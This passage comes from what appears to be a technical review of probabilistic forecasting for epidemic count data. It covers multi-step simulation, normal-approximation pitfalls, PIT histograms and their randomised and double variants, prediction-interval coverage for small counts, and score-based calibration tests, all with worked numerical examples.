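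*Auditable Context-Aware HFMD Forecasting with Structured LLM Agents* (Chae, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models to forecast the next week's count of hand, foot and mouth disease cases. The first turns school calendars, weather and official reports into a score for their expected effect on the disease's spread. The second combines this score with past counts to give a mean and an uncertainty value between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then computes a variance from the uncertainty value and the recent volatility of the counts. The forecast is the negative binomial distribution with that mean and variance, or a Poisson distribution if the variance is no larger than the mean.

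### Forecasting several weeks ahead

In hhh4 and GLARMA, the mean two weeks from now depends on next week's count, which nobody knows yet. In the example with ν = 1 and λ = 0.5, the mean in the second week is 1 if next week brings no cases and 6 if it brings ten. The correct forecast is a mixture of all these negative binomial distributions, weighted by the probability of each count next week. A tempting shortcut is to put next week's mean of 4 into the equation as though it were the observed count. The mean comes out right, but the distribution is too narrow:

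| | One week ahead | Two weeks ahead, shortcut | Two weeks ahead, full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Variance | 12 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Probability of no cases | 11% | 16% | 21% |
| Probability of ten or more | 7.5% | 3.0% | 5.2% |

The full mixture is no longer a negative binomial distribution, or any other standard one. It is still possible to calculate it directly here, but with more weeks or regions the number of possible paths soon becomes unmanageable. Forecasters therefore simulate:

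1. Draw a count for next week from the one-week-ahead distribution.
2. Treat it as observed and calculate the mean for the following week.
3. Draw a count from the new distribution, and continue to the last week of the forecast.
4. Repeat the whole process many times.

The simulated counts at the end of these paths are samples from the forecast distribution. Bracher and Held use 1,000 paths but simulate only up to the week before the target. Each path then implies a negative binomial distribution for the target week, and they average these distributions. This gives smoother probabilities, and no count gets a probability of zero just because no path reached it. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) applies the same method to a neural network. hhh4 has exact formulas for the mean and variance at any horizon, so it needs simulation only for the full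 distribution.

Simulated counts from GLARMA models can become implausibly large, because deviations from the expected count multiply the next mean instead of adding to it. With the Swiss value of φ_1, a count three standard deviations above its mean more than doubles the next week's mean. A higher mean brings a larger standard deviation, which allows bigger jumps. Somaraj, Chougale and colleagues (2026) call such simulations "explosive paths" in *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence using generalized time series regression*, a study of monthly malaria counts in Mumbai. Held and Meyer simulated 1,000 GLARMA paths for 30 weeks of Swiss influenza-like illness. At the seasonal peaks, the 99% quantile reached between 251,000 and 325,000 cases a week, while the fitted model's seasonal curve peaks at about 9,000.

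Somaraj and colleagues deal with this by calculating the mean along each path and reporting the median of these means, so a few extreme paths have little effect on the point forecast. But the predictive distribution still contains the explosive paths, so a hospital that plans for the 95% or 99% quantile would still get an absurd answer.

The Freetown network needs no simulated paths because it has separate outputs for one, two and three months ahead. However, three separate distributions do not show how the monthly counts depend on each other, so they are not enough to forecast the three-month total. With simulated paths, the forecaster can add up the counts along each path. Held and colleagues forecast total case numbers by simulation.

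### Uncertainty about the parameters

The worked examples so far have treated ν, λ and r as known. In practice they are estimated, and errors in them matter more at longer horizons. In the German measles example, the estimate of λ has a standard error of 0.08, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.80. If a district has 100 cases this week, and we ignore the endemic part and the neighbouring districts, the expected count next week is 65, with a range of 49 to 80 from the uncertainty in λ alone. Four weeks ahead, the expected count is 17 and the range is 6 to 41, so the ratio between the ends of the range has grown from 1.6 to 7.

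Many forecasts leave out uncertainty about the model's parameters. Bracher and Held, for example, use plug-in forecasts, which treat the estimated parameters as exact. To include the uncertainty, a forecaster would fit the model by Bayesian methods, with carefully chosen prior distributions for the parameters, and then draw a new set of parameters for each simulated path.

The Ebola model worked this way from the start. In the final fit, the estimated reproduction number for early November 2014 was 1.3, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 3.7. At 0.4 the outbreak would soon die out, and at 3.7 cases would nearly quadruple with each generation of infections. In some versions of the forecast, Funk and colleagues removed the random variation in transmission and reporting, so that most or all of the spread of the forecasts came from uncertainty about the parameters and the current state of the epidemic.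 The best of these versions were better calibrated one and two weeks ahead than the versions that kept the random variation.

Averaging several neural networks captures some of this uncertainty too. Suppose one network predicts a mean of 2 and another a mean of 6, both with r = 2. The average of their distributions has a mean of 4 and a variance of 18, compared with 12 for a single negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and the same r. But all five Freetown networks were trained on the same few years of data, so their predictions could easily be similar and still be wrong.

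### Where normal approximations fail

Some forecasters use a normal distribution for count data, often because their software offers nothing else. Funk and colleagues fitted their Ebola model with a program that could not handle negative binomial observations, so they used a normal approximation on whole numbers instead. They warn that this may have introduced a bias at small counts.

A normal distribution gives every exact count a probability of zero and spreads its probability over values that include impossible counts like 3.7. Rounding to the nearest whole number mostly solves these problems in the middle of the distribution. For example, a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a variance of 12 has 11.5% of its probability between 3.5 and 4.5, close to the 11.0% that a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and variance gives to exactly four cases.

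Values below zero are harder to handle. After rounding, the same normal distribution assigns 5.9% probability to zero and 9.7% to negative counts. If the forecaster counts negative values as zero, the probability of no cases rises to 16% and the mean to 4.2. If the forecaster discards them and rescales the rest, the probability of no cases is 7%. Under the negative binomial, it is 11%. One of the simple models that Funk and colleagues used for comparison takes the first approach, rounding a normal forecast and setting negative values to zero.

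A log-normal distribution avoids negative values but almost rules out zero. The table compares three distributions that start with a mean of 4 and a variance of 12:

| | Negative binomial | Normal, rounded and cut off at zero | Log-normal, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 11% | 16% | 0.8% |
| Ten or more | 7.5% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| Twenty or more | 0.23% | 0.0004% | 0.64% |

An outbreak of twenty or more cases, which could be the one that matters most to a small district, has a probability of 1 in 260,000 under the normal distribution and about 1 in 430 under the negative binomial.

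A normal approximation can put substantial probability below zero even when counts are high. For a Poisson distribution, this probability falls from 2.3% at a mean of 4 to practically zero at a mean of 25. But for a negative binomial distribution with r = 2, the standard deviation never falls below 71% of the mean, so the normal approximation has about 8% of its probability below zero even at a mean of 500. Real data can be at least as spread out. The Freetown counts have a mean of 20.4 and a variance of 332, and a normal distribution with these values has 13% of its probability below zero.

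King and Kowal (2021) argue in *Warped Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series of Counts* that rounding the final forecast is not enough, because the model has still been fitted as though the data were continuous. They make rounding part of the model. A hidden, normally distributed value changes over time, and the observed count is a transformed and rounded version of it. When they fit the model, they treat an observed count of 3 as showing only that the hidden value lies in a certain interval. Every hidden value below zero becomes a count of zero, so the model can produce a long run of weeks without cases when the hidden value stays negative.

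## Checking calibration when the outcome is a whole number

The usual way to check calibration is to draw a histogram of the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed value. An ideal forecaster's histogram is flat for a continuous outcome, apart from random variation, but full of spikes and gaps for a small count.

### Why the PIT of a count is not uniform

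Take a continuous forecast with cumulative distribution F, and suppose it is ideal, so that the outcome Y really does follow F. For any u between 0 and 1, F(Y) is at most u exactly when Y is at most the u-quantile, F⁻¹(u). So

Pr(F(Y) ≤ u) = Pr(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

which means that F(Y) is uniform. The result doesn't depend on the shape of F, so an assessor can put PIT values from different weeks, places and models into one histogram.

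The last step fails for counts. The cumulative probability P(k) rises in jumps, and for most values of u there is no count at which it equals u. If the forecast is a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the PIT can take only these values:

| Count | Probability | PIT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.736 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.920 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.981 |
| 4 or more | 0.019 | 0.996 or higher |

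Suppose the forecast is perfect and the PIT values are sorted into ten equal bins. About 37% of the values fall between 0.3 and 0.4, another 37% between 0.7 and 0.8, and the remaining 26% above 0.9. The other seven bins are empty. *Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* (2019) shows that the PIT is at most s with probability s only if s is one of the cumulative probabilities P(k). Here the condition holds at s = 0.368 but not at s = 0.5, where the probability is still 0.368.

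The mean is wrong too. P(Y) is the probability that a second count X, drawn independently from the same distribution, is no larger than Y. Since X is as likely to be above Y as below it,

E[P(Y)] = Pr(X ≤ Y) = ½ + ½ Pr(X = Y) = ½ + ½ Σ p(k)²

Two independent draws of a continuous outcome never tie, so the mean PIT is 0.5 if the forecast is perfect. Two independent counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 1 tie 30.9% of the time, which raises the mean PIT of a perfect forecast to 0.654. An assessor who expected 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too low.

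The problem shrinks as counts grow. For an ideal forecast, the mean PIT is 0.552 for a negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and r = 2, 0.528 for a Poisson distribution with mean 25, and 0.506 for one with mean 563. Using the ordinary PIT would do little harm for weekly Ebola cases in the DRC, but it would be useless for those in Uganda.

### The randomised PIT

A count y takes up a whole step of the cumulative distribution, from P(y−1) to P(y). The ordinary PIT always uses the top of the step. The randomised PIT uses a random point on it:

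u = P(y−1) + v[P(y) − P(y−1)]

where v is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else. If the forecast is Poisson with mean 1, the count is 1 and v is 0.25, then u = 0.368 + 0.25 × 0.368 = 0.460.

To see that u is uniform for an ideal forecast, pick any s between 0 and 1 and let k be the count whose step contains it. Then u is at most s in two cases. Either the count is below k, which has probability P(k−1), or the count is k and the random point falls in the part of the step below s. Adding the two gives

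Pr(u ≤ s) = P(k−1) + p(k) × [s − P(k−1)] / p(k) = s

The p(k) cancels because the step for a count k has length p(k), the probability of that count. Equation 16 in Funk and colleagues' Ebola paper and the *pit_histogram_sample* help page of the scoringutils package incorrectly show P(y) as the first term, which can give values above 1.

The argument also applies to outcomes that are not counts. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that when an outcome follows a fixed distribution, the randomised PIT computed from that distribution is uniform, even if the distribution is partly continuous and partly discrete.

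Randomisation adds noise. In the district with a Poisson mean of 0.6, a week without cases can give any value from 0 to 0.549, so two assessors with identical data will draw different histograms. Assessors can easily reduce the noise by repeating the randomisation. Funk and colleagues did this ten times for each formal test of uniformity, and the p-values barely changed.

If the forecast is a set of simulated counts, the assessor can rank the observed count among them, breaking ties at random. Thorarinsdottir (2013) does this with 499 simulations per forecast in *Calibration diagnostics for point process models via the probability integral transform*. The rank is then a whole number from 1 to 500, and each value is equally likely if the simulations come from the true distribution. Ranks are especially useful when there are few simulations. With only 20, up to one observation in 21 will exceed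 every simulated count even if the model is perfect, yet using the 20 counts directly as the forecast distribution would give such observations zero probability.

### A histogram without random numbers

The randomness isn't necessary. Czado, Gneiting and Held (2009), in *Predictive Model Assessment for Count Data*, proposed spreading each observation evenly over its step instead of picking one point on it. The method is:

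1. For each forecast and observed count y, calculate the ends of the step, a = P(y−1) and b = P(y).
2. Define a function F(u) that is 0 up to a, rises in a straight line as (u − a)/(b − a), and is 1 from b onwards.
3. Average these functions over all the forecasts to get F̄(u).
4. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into J equal bins. The share in bin j is F̄(j/J) − F̄((j−1)/J).
5. Multiply each share by J, so that a flat histogram has a height of 1.

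This gives the average histogram over infinitely many repeats of the randomisation. The example below uses three observations and four bins. The first two forecasts are Poisson with mean 1, and the third is negative binomial with mean 4 and r = 2.

| Forecast and count | Step | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, 0 cases | 0 to 0.368 | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0 | 0 |
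| Poisson, 1 case | 0.368 to 0.736 | 0 | 0.359 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Negative binomial, 6 cases | 0.737 to 0.805 | 0 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.804 |
| Average share | | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.279 | 0.268 |
| Height | | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.12 | 1.07 |

In the first row, 0.25/0.368, or 68%, of the step lies below 0.25. The other entries are calculated the same way. We can place the count of 6 within the forecast much more precisely than the count of 0, because the step for 6 is only 0.068 wide, while the step for 0 covers more than a third of the range.

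If a forecast gave the observed count a probability of zero, the step at that count has no width, and the formula in the second stage divides by zero. This can easily happen with simulated forecasts, when no simulation produced the observed count. In a comment in *R/pit.R*, the code behind the histograms in the surveillance package, Paul and Meyer (2015) say that a model is bad if this happens.

### What the shapes mean

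The following long-run averages from three forecasters illustrate the standard interpretations of departures from a flat histogram. The first forecaster issues a Poisson distribution with mean 4 when counts follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and r = 2. The second issues that negative binomial distribution when counts follow the Poisson distribution with mean 4. The third issues a Poisson distribution with mean 5 when the true mean is 4.

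| Fault | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 37% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 25% | U |
| Too wide | 6% | 17% | 31% | 34% | 12% | Hump |
| Too high | 34% | 24% | 19% | 14% | 9% | Downward slope |

When forecasts are too narrow, too many observations fall in the tails, and the histogram is U-shaped. When they are too wide, too many observations fall near the middle, and the histogram has a hump. If forecasts are too high, most observations fall in their lower half, so the histogram slopes down from left to right. It slopes up if forecasts are too low. The U and the hump in the table are asymmetrical because the distributions are skewed.

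The histograms for the measles forecasts in *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package surveillance* slope downward on the right for all three models compared, a sign that each tended to predict more cases than occurred. Histograms are often harder to read than these. Held and Meyer drew them for 213 one-week-ahead forecasts of Swiss influenza-like illness and found a distinct peak in the first bin for hhh4, GLARMA and ARIMA. The peak could mean that the forecasts were too high or too narrow, but Held and Meyer saw no clear evidence of miscalibration overall.

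Chance alone makes histograms uneven. With 213 forecasts and ten bins, about 21 values should fall in each bin, with a standard deviation of about 4, so anything from 13 to 30 is unremarkable. Using fewer bins reduces this variation relative to the expected count. Another option, from *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), is to plot the share of PIT values at or below u against u, which requires no bins. If the forecasts are calibrated, the curve should lie close to the diagonal.

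Faults are particularly hard to find when counts are very low. Thorarinsdottir scattered 73 random points over a square, much more densely on one side than the other, and divided it into 400 cells with between 0 and 3 points each. The PIT histogram for a model that assumed the same density everywhere was not significantly different from the histogram for the true model. The two models could be distinguished with ten such patterns, or with one pattern that had about three times as many points. With an average of 0.18 points per cell, the wrong model gave every cell an 83% probability of being empty, so its histogram spread each empty cell over the range from 0 to 0.83. A district that reports a case only once every few months poses the same problem.

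### Comparing how often each count occurs

Czado and colleagues also proposed marginal calibration diagrams, which compare how often each count was forecast to occur with how often it did occur. For each k, the assessor averages the forecast probabilities,

p̄(k) = [p_1(k) + … + p_n(k)] / n

and plots the result beside the share of observations that were exactly k. A common variant plots the difference between the average P(k) and the share of observations at or below k.

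Suppose 1,000 district-weeks all have a Poisson forecast with mean 0.6, but the counts really follow a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and r = 0.5. On average, the diagram would contain these numbers:

| Cases in the week | Weeks expected from the forecasts | Weeks observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 549 | 674 |
| 1 | 329 | 184 |
| 2 | 99 | 75 |
| 3 or more | 23 | 67 |

The forecasts have the right mean, but they predict too few quiet weeks and only a third as many weeks with three or more cases as occurred. A PIT histogram would also be uneven, but the marginal diagram is in the units a health agency uses and shows which counts have the wrong forecast probabilities.

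*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* uses simulation to judge whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The assessor draws artificial counts from the average forecast distribution, as many as there are observations, then recalculates the curve, and repeats this 1,000 times. The band that contains 90% of the simulated curves shows how much variation to expect from marginally calibrated forecasts.

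A marginal diagram can miss large errors because it doesn't match individual forecasts with their outcomes. Suppose half the weeks in a district are quiet, with a Poisson mean of 1, and half are outbreak weeks, with a mean of 6. A forecaster who always predicts a mean of 6 in quiet weeks and 1 in outbreak weeks is perfectly calibrated marginally. The PIT histogram shows the mistake, with about 47% of the values in the first of ten bins and 47% in the last. A PIT histogram can also miss errors that a marginal diagram shows. Gneiting and colleagues describe an "unfocused" forecaster, who blends the true distribution with a copy shifted up or down at random. This forecaster has a uniform PIT but predicts a wider overall spread of outcomes than occurs.

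### Why a flat histogram does not prove calibration

Errors in different forecasts can cancel out when their PIT values are pooled. Gneiting and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from Hamill, in which every forecast distribution is wrong. A third are too high by half a standard deviation, a third are too low by the same amount, and a third have a variance that is 69% too large. Yet the cumulative distribution of the pooled PIT values is never more than 0.0032 away from uniform, so checking them for uniformity would not detect these errors with any realistic number of forecasts.

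With counts, the cancellation can be exact. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, construct an example with three possible outcomes, which could be 0, 1 or 2 cases a week in a village. The forecaster issues six different forecasts equally often. The last column lists the heights of the five PIT histogram bins for each forecast separately.

| Forecast for 0, 1, 2 cases | True probabilities | Histogram heights |
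|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 30%, 10% | 1, 1, 1, 1.5, 0.5 |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.5 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 10%, 60%, 30% | 0.5, 1, 1, 1, 1.5 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 20%, 60%, 20% | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 30%, 10%, 60% | 1.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average: 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

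All six forecasts are wrong, yet the histogram is completely flat and the marginal diagram is perfect. Even a closer check of single events would not reveal the errors. For example, two of the forecasts give a 40% chance of no cases. There are no cases 60% of the time after one and 20% of the time after the other, but 40% of the time overall, which matches the forecast probability.

What these forecasts lack is auto-calibration, the strictest form of calibration that depends only on forecasts and outcomes. A count forecast is auto-calibrated if

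Pr(Y = k | the forecast is p) = p(k) for every k

Forecasts are auto-calibrated if, across all the occasions when the forecaster issued a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. Auto-calibrated forecasts always have a uniform randomised PIT and are marginally calibrated, but forecasts can have both properties without being auto-calibrated.

Auto-calibration doesn't guarantee an informative forecast, since someone who issues the correct long-run distribution every week is also auto-calibrated. It is also very hard to check directly. The village forecaster has only six forecasts, so an assessor with enough data could check each one separately, but a model like hhh4 may issue a slightly different distribution every week and never repeat one. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) notes that tests for auto-calibration exist but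 that it is difficult to assess in practice, which is why people use weaker checks.

The exception is an outcome with only two possible values. Resin and colleagues point out that a uniform randomised PIT is then equivalent to auto-calibration. So if an agency only needs the probability of at least one case, an assessor can fully check that forecast's calibration by comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies. The equivalence does not hold when there are three or more possible outcomes.

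A practical precaution is to draw separate histograms for groups of forecasts in which errors are likely to differ, such as growing and shrinking outbreaks, or large and small districts. If a model predicts too few cases while an outbreak grows and too many while it shrinks, the separate histograms will slope in opposite directions, but a combined histogram can partly hide both slopes. Each separate histogram contains fewer forecasts, so it shows more random variation.

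### The double PIT

Yang (2024), in *Double Probability Integral Transform Residuals for Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes*, takes a different approach to the original problem. Instead of changing the PIT to make it uniform, Yang works out what distribution the ordinary PIT should have if the model is right, and then transforms it a second time using that distribution. The calculation for observation i has three steps:

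1. Calculate the ordinary PIT, a = P_i(y_i).
2. For every other forecast j, find the largest cumulative probability P_j(k) that is no greater than a, or use 0 if there isn't one.
3. Average the results.

The second step gives the probability that forecast j would produce a PIT of a or less if it were correct. The average of these probabilities therefore estimates how often such values should occur across all the forecasts.

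Suppose there are four Poisson forecasts, with means of 1, 0.6, 2 and 4, and the observed count for the first is 1. Its PIT is 0.736. The largest cumulative probabilities that do not exceed 0.736 in the other three forecasts are 0.549, 0.677 and 0.629, so the double PIT is their average, 0.618. The second transformation lowers the value, which corrects for the tendency of ordinary PIT values to be too high. The method uses no random numbers, and each observation keeps a single value that the assessor can inspect.

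The method works only if the forecasts vary. If all four had been Poisson with mean 1, the second step would have returned 0.736 every time and changed nothing. Yang therefore requires at least one continuous explanatory variable, such as temperature, so that the steps of different forecasts fall in different places. A model that predicts from last week's count alone might not meet this condition when counts are low, because it would keep producing the same few distributions.

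Yang designed the double PIT for checking fitted regression models. The shape of its plot against the uniform distribution can point to faults such as too little spread in the model, but Yang warns that it has limited power to detect errors in the mean. For those, Yang adds an "ordered curve", which compares running totals of the observed counts and the fitted means. Yang and Lee provide both tools in the R package *assessor*.

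Resin and colleagues formalised the idea as double PIT calibration. A forecaster is double PIT calibrated if the ordinary PIT has exactly the distribution that the forecasts imply. For continuous forecasts, this is the same as having a uniform PIT. For discrete outcomes, they proved that auto-calibration implies double PIT calibration, and that the other earlier notions are logically independent of it. A forecaster can therefore pass the randomised PIT and marginal checks and fail this one, or the reverse.

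The village forecasts are an example of the first case. If they were right, the ordinary PIT would equal 0.6 in 20% of weeks, but it does so in 23.3%. It equals 0.4 in 15% of weeks, when it should do so in 16.7%. So the double PIT detects a fault that the randomised PIT and the marginal diagram both miss.

For the second case, Resin and colleagues use three equally common forecasts. One gives the lowest outcome a 50% chance, but that outcome never occurs when this forecast is issued. Another makes the same error with the highest outcome. The forecasts are still double PIT calibrated, because the errors happen to produce the right mix of PIT values. But the lowest outcome occurs only 17% of the time, half the forecast 33%, which a marginal diagram would show. Resin and colleagues recommend combining checks based on different notions of calibration, because each check misses some kinds of error.

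How much the double PIT adds in practice depends on the amount of data. In the village, the largest discrepancy is 3.3 percentage points. A difference of that size reaches two standard errors after about 580 independent forecasts, which is about eleven years of weekly forecasts for a single place.

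## Prediction intervals and calibration tests for counts

Assessors usually check prediction intervals by their coverage. With small counts, 50% intervals that contain 80% of the observations are often not too wide, although such high coverage would normally suggest that they are.

### Why integer intervals cover too much

If a forecaster knows that a district's weekly count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the 25% quantile of the forecast is 0, because a count of 0 has a probability of 37%. The 75% quantile is 2, because a count of 0 or 1 has a probability of only 73.6%. The central 50% interval therefore runs from 0 to 2 and contains 92% of the observations. The 90% interval runs from 0 to 3 and contains 98%.

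Every ideal count forecast has this property to some degree. Let l and u be the ends of a central interval with nominal level 1 − α. By the definition of a quantile, P(l−1) is below α/2 and P(u) is at least 1 − α/2, so

Pr(l ≤ Y ≤ u) = P(u) − P(l−1) > 1 − α

The excess is never more than p(l) + p(u), the probability of the two end points, so it shrinks as counts grow.

| Ideal forecast | 50% interval | Coverage | 90% interval | Coverage |
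|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 0.6 | 0–1 | 88% | 0–2 | 98% |
| Poisson, mean 1 | 0–2 | 92% | 0–3 | 98% |
| Negative binomial, mean 4, r = 2 | 1–6 | 69% | 0–11 | 96% |
| Poisson, mean 25 | 22–28 | 52% | 17–33 | 91% |

For a negative binomial distribution with mean 500 and r = 10, the excess is less than half a percentage point.

*Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) notes that exact coverage may be impossible when the outcome is discrete. Choosing the interval differently doesn't solve this problem. For a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, the interval with coverage closest to 50% is 1 to 2, which has a probability of 55% but leaves out zero, one of the two most likely counts.

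Someone who compared 92% with 50% would call this forecaster underconfident and ask for narrower intervals. The standard summaries lead to the same conclusion. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* defines coverage deviation as nominal minus actual coverage, averaged over a set of intervals. For this ideal forecaster's 50% and 90% intervals, the coverage deviation is −25 percentage points.

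Over-coverage can also hide forecasts that are too narrow. Suppose the forecaster still issues a Poisson distribution with mean 1, but the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 1 and r = 0.5. The true variance is 3, three times the forecast variance. Yet the 90% interval from 0 to 3 contains 92% of the observations, so its coverage looks almost perfect.

An assessor who has the full distributions can calculate the coverage that the forecasts themselves imply, by adding up the probability inside each interval and averaging. Huang does this in *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* for one-week-ahead forecasts of syphilis in Japan's 47 prefectures:

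| Nominal level | Coverage implied by the forecasts | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.1% | 78.1% |
| 80% | 92.7% | 92.0% |
| 90% | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

At every level, these intervals contain a slightly smaller share of observations than the implied coverage, by a percentage point at most. They look much too wide when compared with the nominal levels instead.

### Checking each quantile from both sides

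If the assessor has only quantiles, the implied coverage is unknown. But there is still a condition that the quantiles of a calibrated forecast should meet. If q is the forecast quantile at level α, then

Pr(Y < q) ≤ α ≤ Pr(Y ≤ q)

Let q be the α-quantile of a calibrated forecast. A continuous outcome almost never equals q, so the probability of an outcome below q and the probability of an outcome at or below q are both α. For a count, these probabilities differ by the probability that the count equals q. The scoringutils paper defines quantile coverage as the proportion of observations smaller than the quantile, so a 25% quantile of zero always has a coverage of zero, however good the forecast, because counts cannot be negative.

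The table applies the condition to the Poisson forecast with mean 1, first when the forecast is correct and then when the counts follow the negative binomial distribution with r = 0.5.

| Level | Forecast quantile | Forecast right: below q | At or below q | Forecast too narrow: below q | At or below q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 58% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 58% |
| 50% | 1 | 37% | 74% | 58% | 77% |
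| 75% | 2 | 74% | 92% | 77% | 87% |
| 95% | 3 | 92% | 98% | 87% | 92% |

The correct forecast meets the condition at all five levels, but the narrow one fails at three. More than half the observations are below its median, and only 92% are at or below its 95% quantile. The failure at the 95% quantile is the one that matters to a hospital, and the coverage of the 90% interval did not reveal it.

Coverage plots show, at every quantile level, the share of observations below the predicted quantile and the share at or below it. *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time* (Wolffram, 2025) presents them as a tool for quantile forecasts that is especially valuable when counts are low. The diagonal, where the observed share equals the nominal level, should lie between the two shares. A wide gap between them reflects how little we can learn about the quantile from small counts, not a fault in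 the forecast.

By the same reasoning, an interval should contain the outcome with at least the nominal probability when its endpoints are included, and at most that probability when they are excluded. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score* (2025) also limits how conservative a calibrated interval can be, so a forecaster can't pass just by issuing very wide intervals.

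That paper describes calibration averaged over all forecasts as arguably a minimum requirement, because errors in different situations can cancel, as they can in a pooled PIT histogram. Resin and colleagues therefore also define a stricter version, in which the assessor groups forecasts by the value of their α-quantile and checks both shares within each group.

### Counting ties as one half

Another solution is to count an observation equal to the quantile as half below it. Zens and Bijak (2026), in *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models*, do this for monthly asylum applications in the 27 EU countries, some of which have many months with few or no applications. Their coverage measure is

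C(α) = share of observations below q + ½ × share equal to q

which is the coverage an assessor would get on average by breaking ties at random. One month ahead, the average coverage across countries was 49.0% at the median, 90.4% at the 90% quantile and 94.8% at the 95% quantile. Six months ahead, the 90% quantile covered 95.0%. Zens and Bijak suggest that the uncertainty in their models, which let application rates drift like a random walk, may grow too quickly at longer horizons.

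These results probably make the forecasts look slightly better than they are, because for each country Zens and Bijak report the coverage of whichever of 57 models scored best on the same 100 forecasts.

Half-counting conveniently gives a single number per quantile, but even an ideal forecast doesn't necessarily match the nominal level. For the correct Poisson forecast with mean 1, the measure is 95% at the 95% quantile, but 83% at the 75% quantile and 18% at both the 25% and the 5% quantile. These deviations partly cancel out when forecasts vary, except at the lowest quantiles, because no count can fall below a quantile of zero and half of all zeros count as covered.

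For Hungary, the 1% quantile had a coverage of 11.0% and the 5% quantile 14.0%. Zens and Bijak link the deviations to government policy, but the same measure would also give 11% at the 1% level for ideal forecasts in a country with no applications in 22% of months. These figures alone therefore do not show that the Hungarian forecasts were poor.

If the full distribution is available, the assessor can give ties a weight of [α − P(q−1)]/p(q) instead of one half. The expected coverage of an ideal forecast is then exactly α, for the same reason that its randomised PIT is uniform.

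### Tests based on scores

With coverage plots, the assessor must judge whether a deviation is larger than chance would produce. Wei and Held proposed formal tests for counts in 2014, which Meyer and Wei document in *calibrationTest* for the R package surveillance. The tests compare the actual scores with those expected if the forecasts were correct, which can be calculated from the forecast probabilities. If the actual scores are much worse or much better than expected, something is wrong with the forecasts.

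For forecast i, let S_i be the score, and let E_i and V_i be the mean and variance that the score would have if the count really followed the forecast. The code by Meyer (2015), in *Calibration tests for count data based on proper scoring rules*, offers two statistics:

Z = Σ(S_i − E_i) / √(ΣV_i)

Z* = (1/√n) Σ [(S_i − E_i) / √V_i]

The first statistic subtracts the expected mean score from the observed mean score and divides the difference by its standard error. The second, the default, standardises each score before averaging, so forecasts with highly variable scores don't dominate. For a large number of independent, correct forecasts, both statistics approximately follow a standard normal distribution, and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The user can choose the logarithmic score, the ranked probability score or the Dawid-Sebastiani score (DSS).

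The DSS version is simple enough to work out by hand. The score is the squared standardised error, (Y − μ)²/σ², plus a term that depends only on the forecast and cancels when E_i is subtracted. For a Poisson forecast σ² = μ, so the squared standardised error is

X = (Y − μ)²/μ

Its mean is 1, because E[(Y − μ)²] is the variance, μ. The fourth central moment of a Poisson distribution, E[(Y − μ)⁴], is μ + 3μ², so

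Var(X) = (μ + 3μ²)/μ² − 1 = 2 + 1/μ

For a normal forecast, the variance of X is always 2. A test that assumes this value underestimates the standard error when counts are low, and so rejects too many correct forecasts. For a negative binomial forecast, the variance is 2 + 6/r + 1/σ². The middle term does not depend on the mean, so when r is small the variance stays well above 2 even for large counts. The last column of the table below gives the rejection rate when there are many forecasts and all of them are correct.

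| Correct forecast | Variance of X | Rejected by a 5% test that assumes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 5% |
| Poisson, mean 25 | 2.04 | 5% |
| Poisson, mean 1 | 3 | 11% |
| Poisson, mean 0.1 | 12 | 42% |
| Negative binomial, mean 4, r = 2 | 5.08 | 22% |
| Negative binomial, mean 500, r = 2 | 5.00 | 22% |

*Calibration tests for Poisson or NegBin predictions*, a file of checks for the same package, contains an example with six counts from a negative binomial distribution with r = 0.5. If the forecasts are Poisson with the right means, the calculation is:

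| Forecast mean | Count | X | (X − 1)/√(2 + 1/μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 | −0.44 |
| 3.14 | 5 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 14 | 10.67 | 6.57 |
| 100 | 63 | 13.69 | 8.95 |

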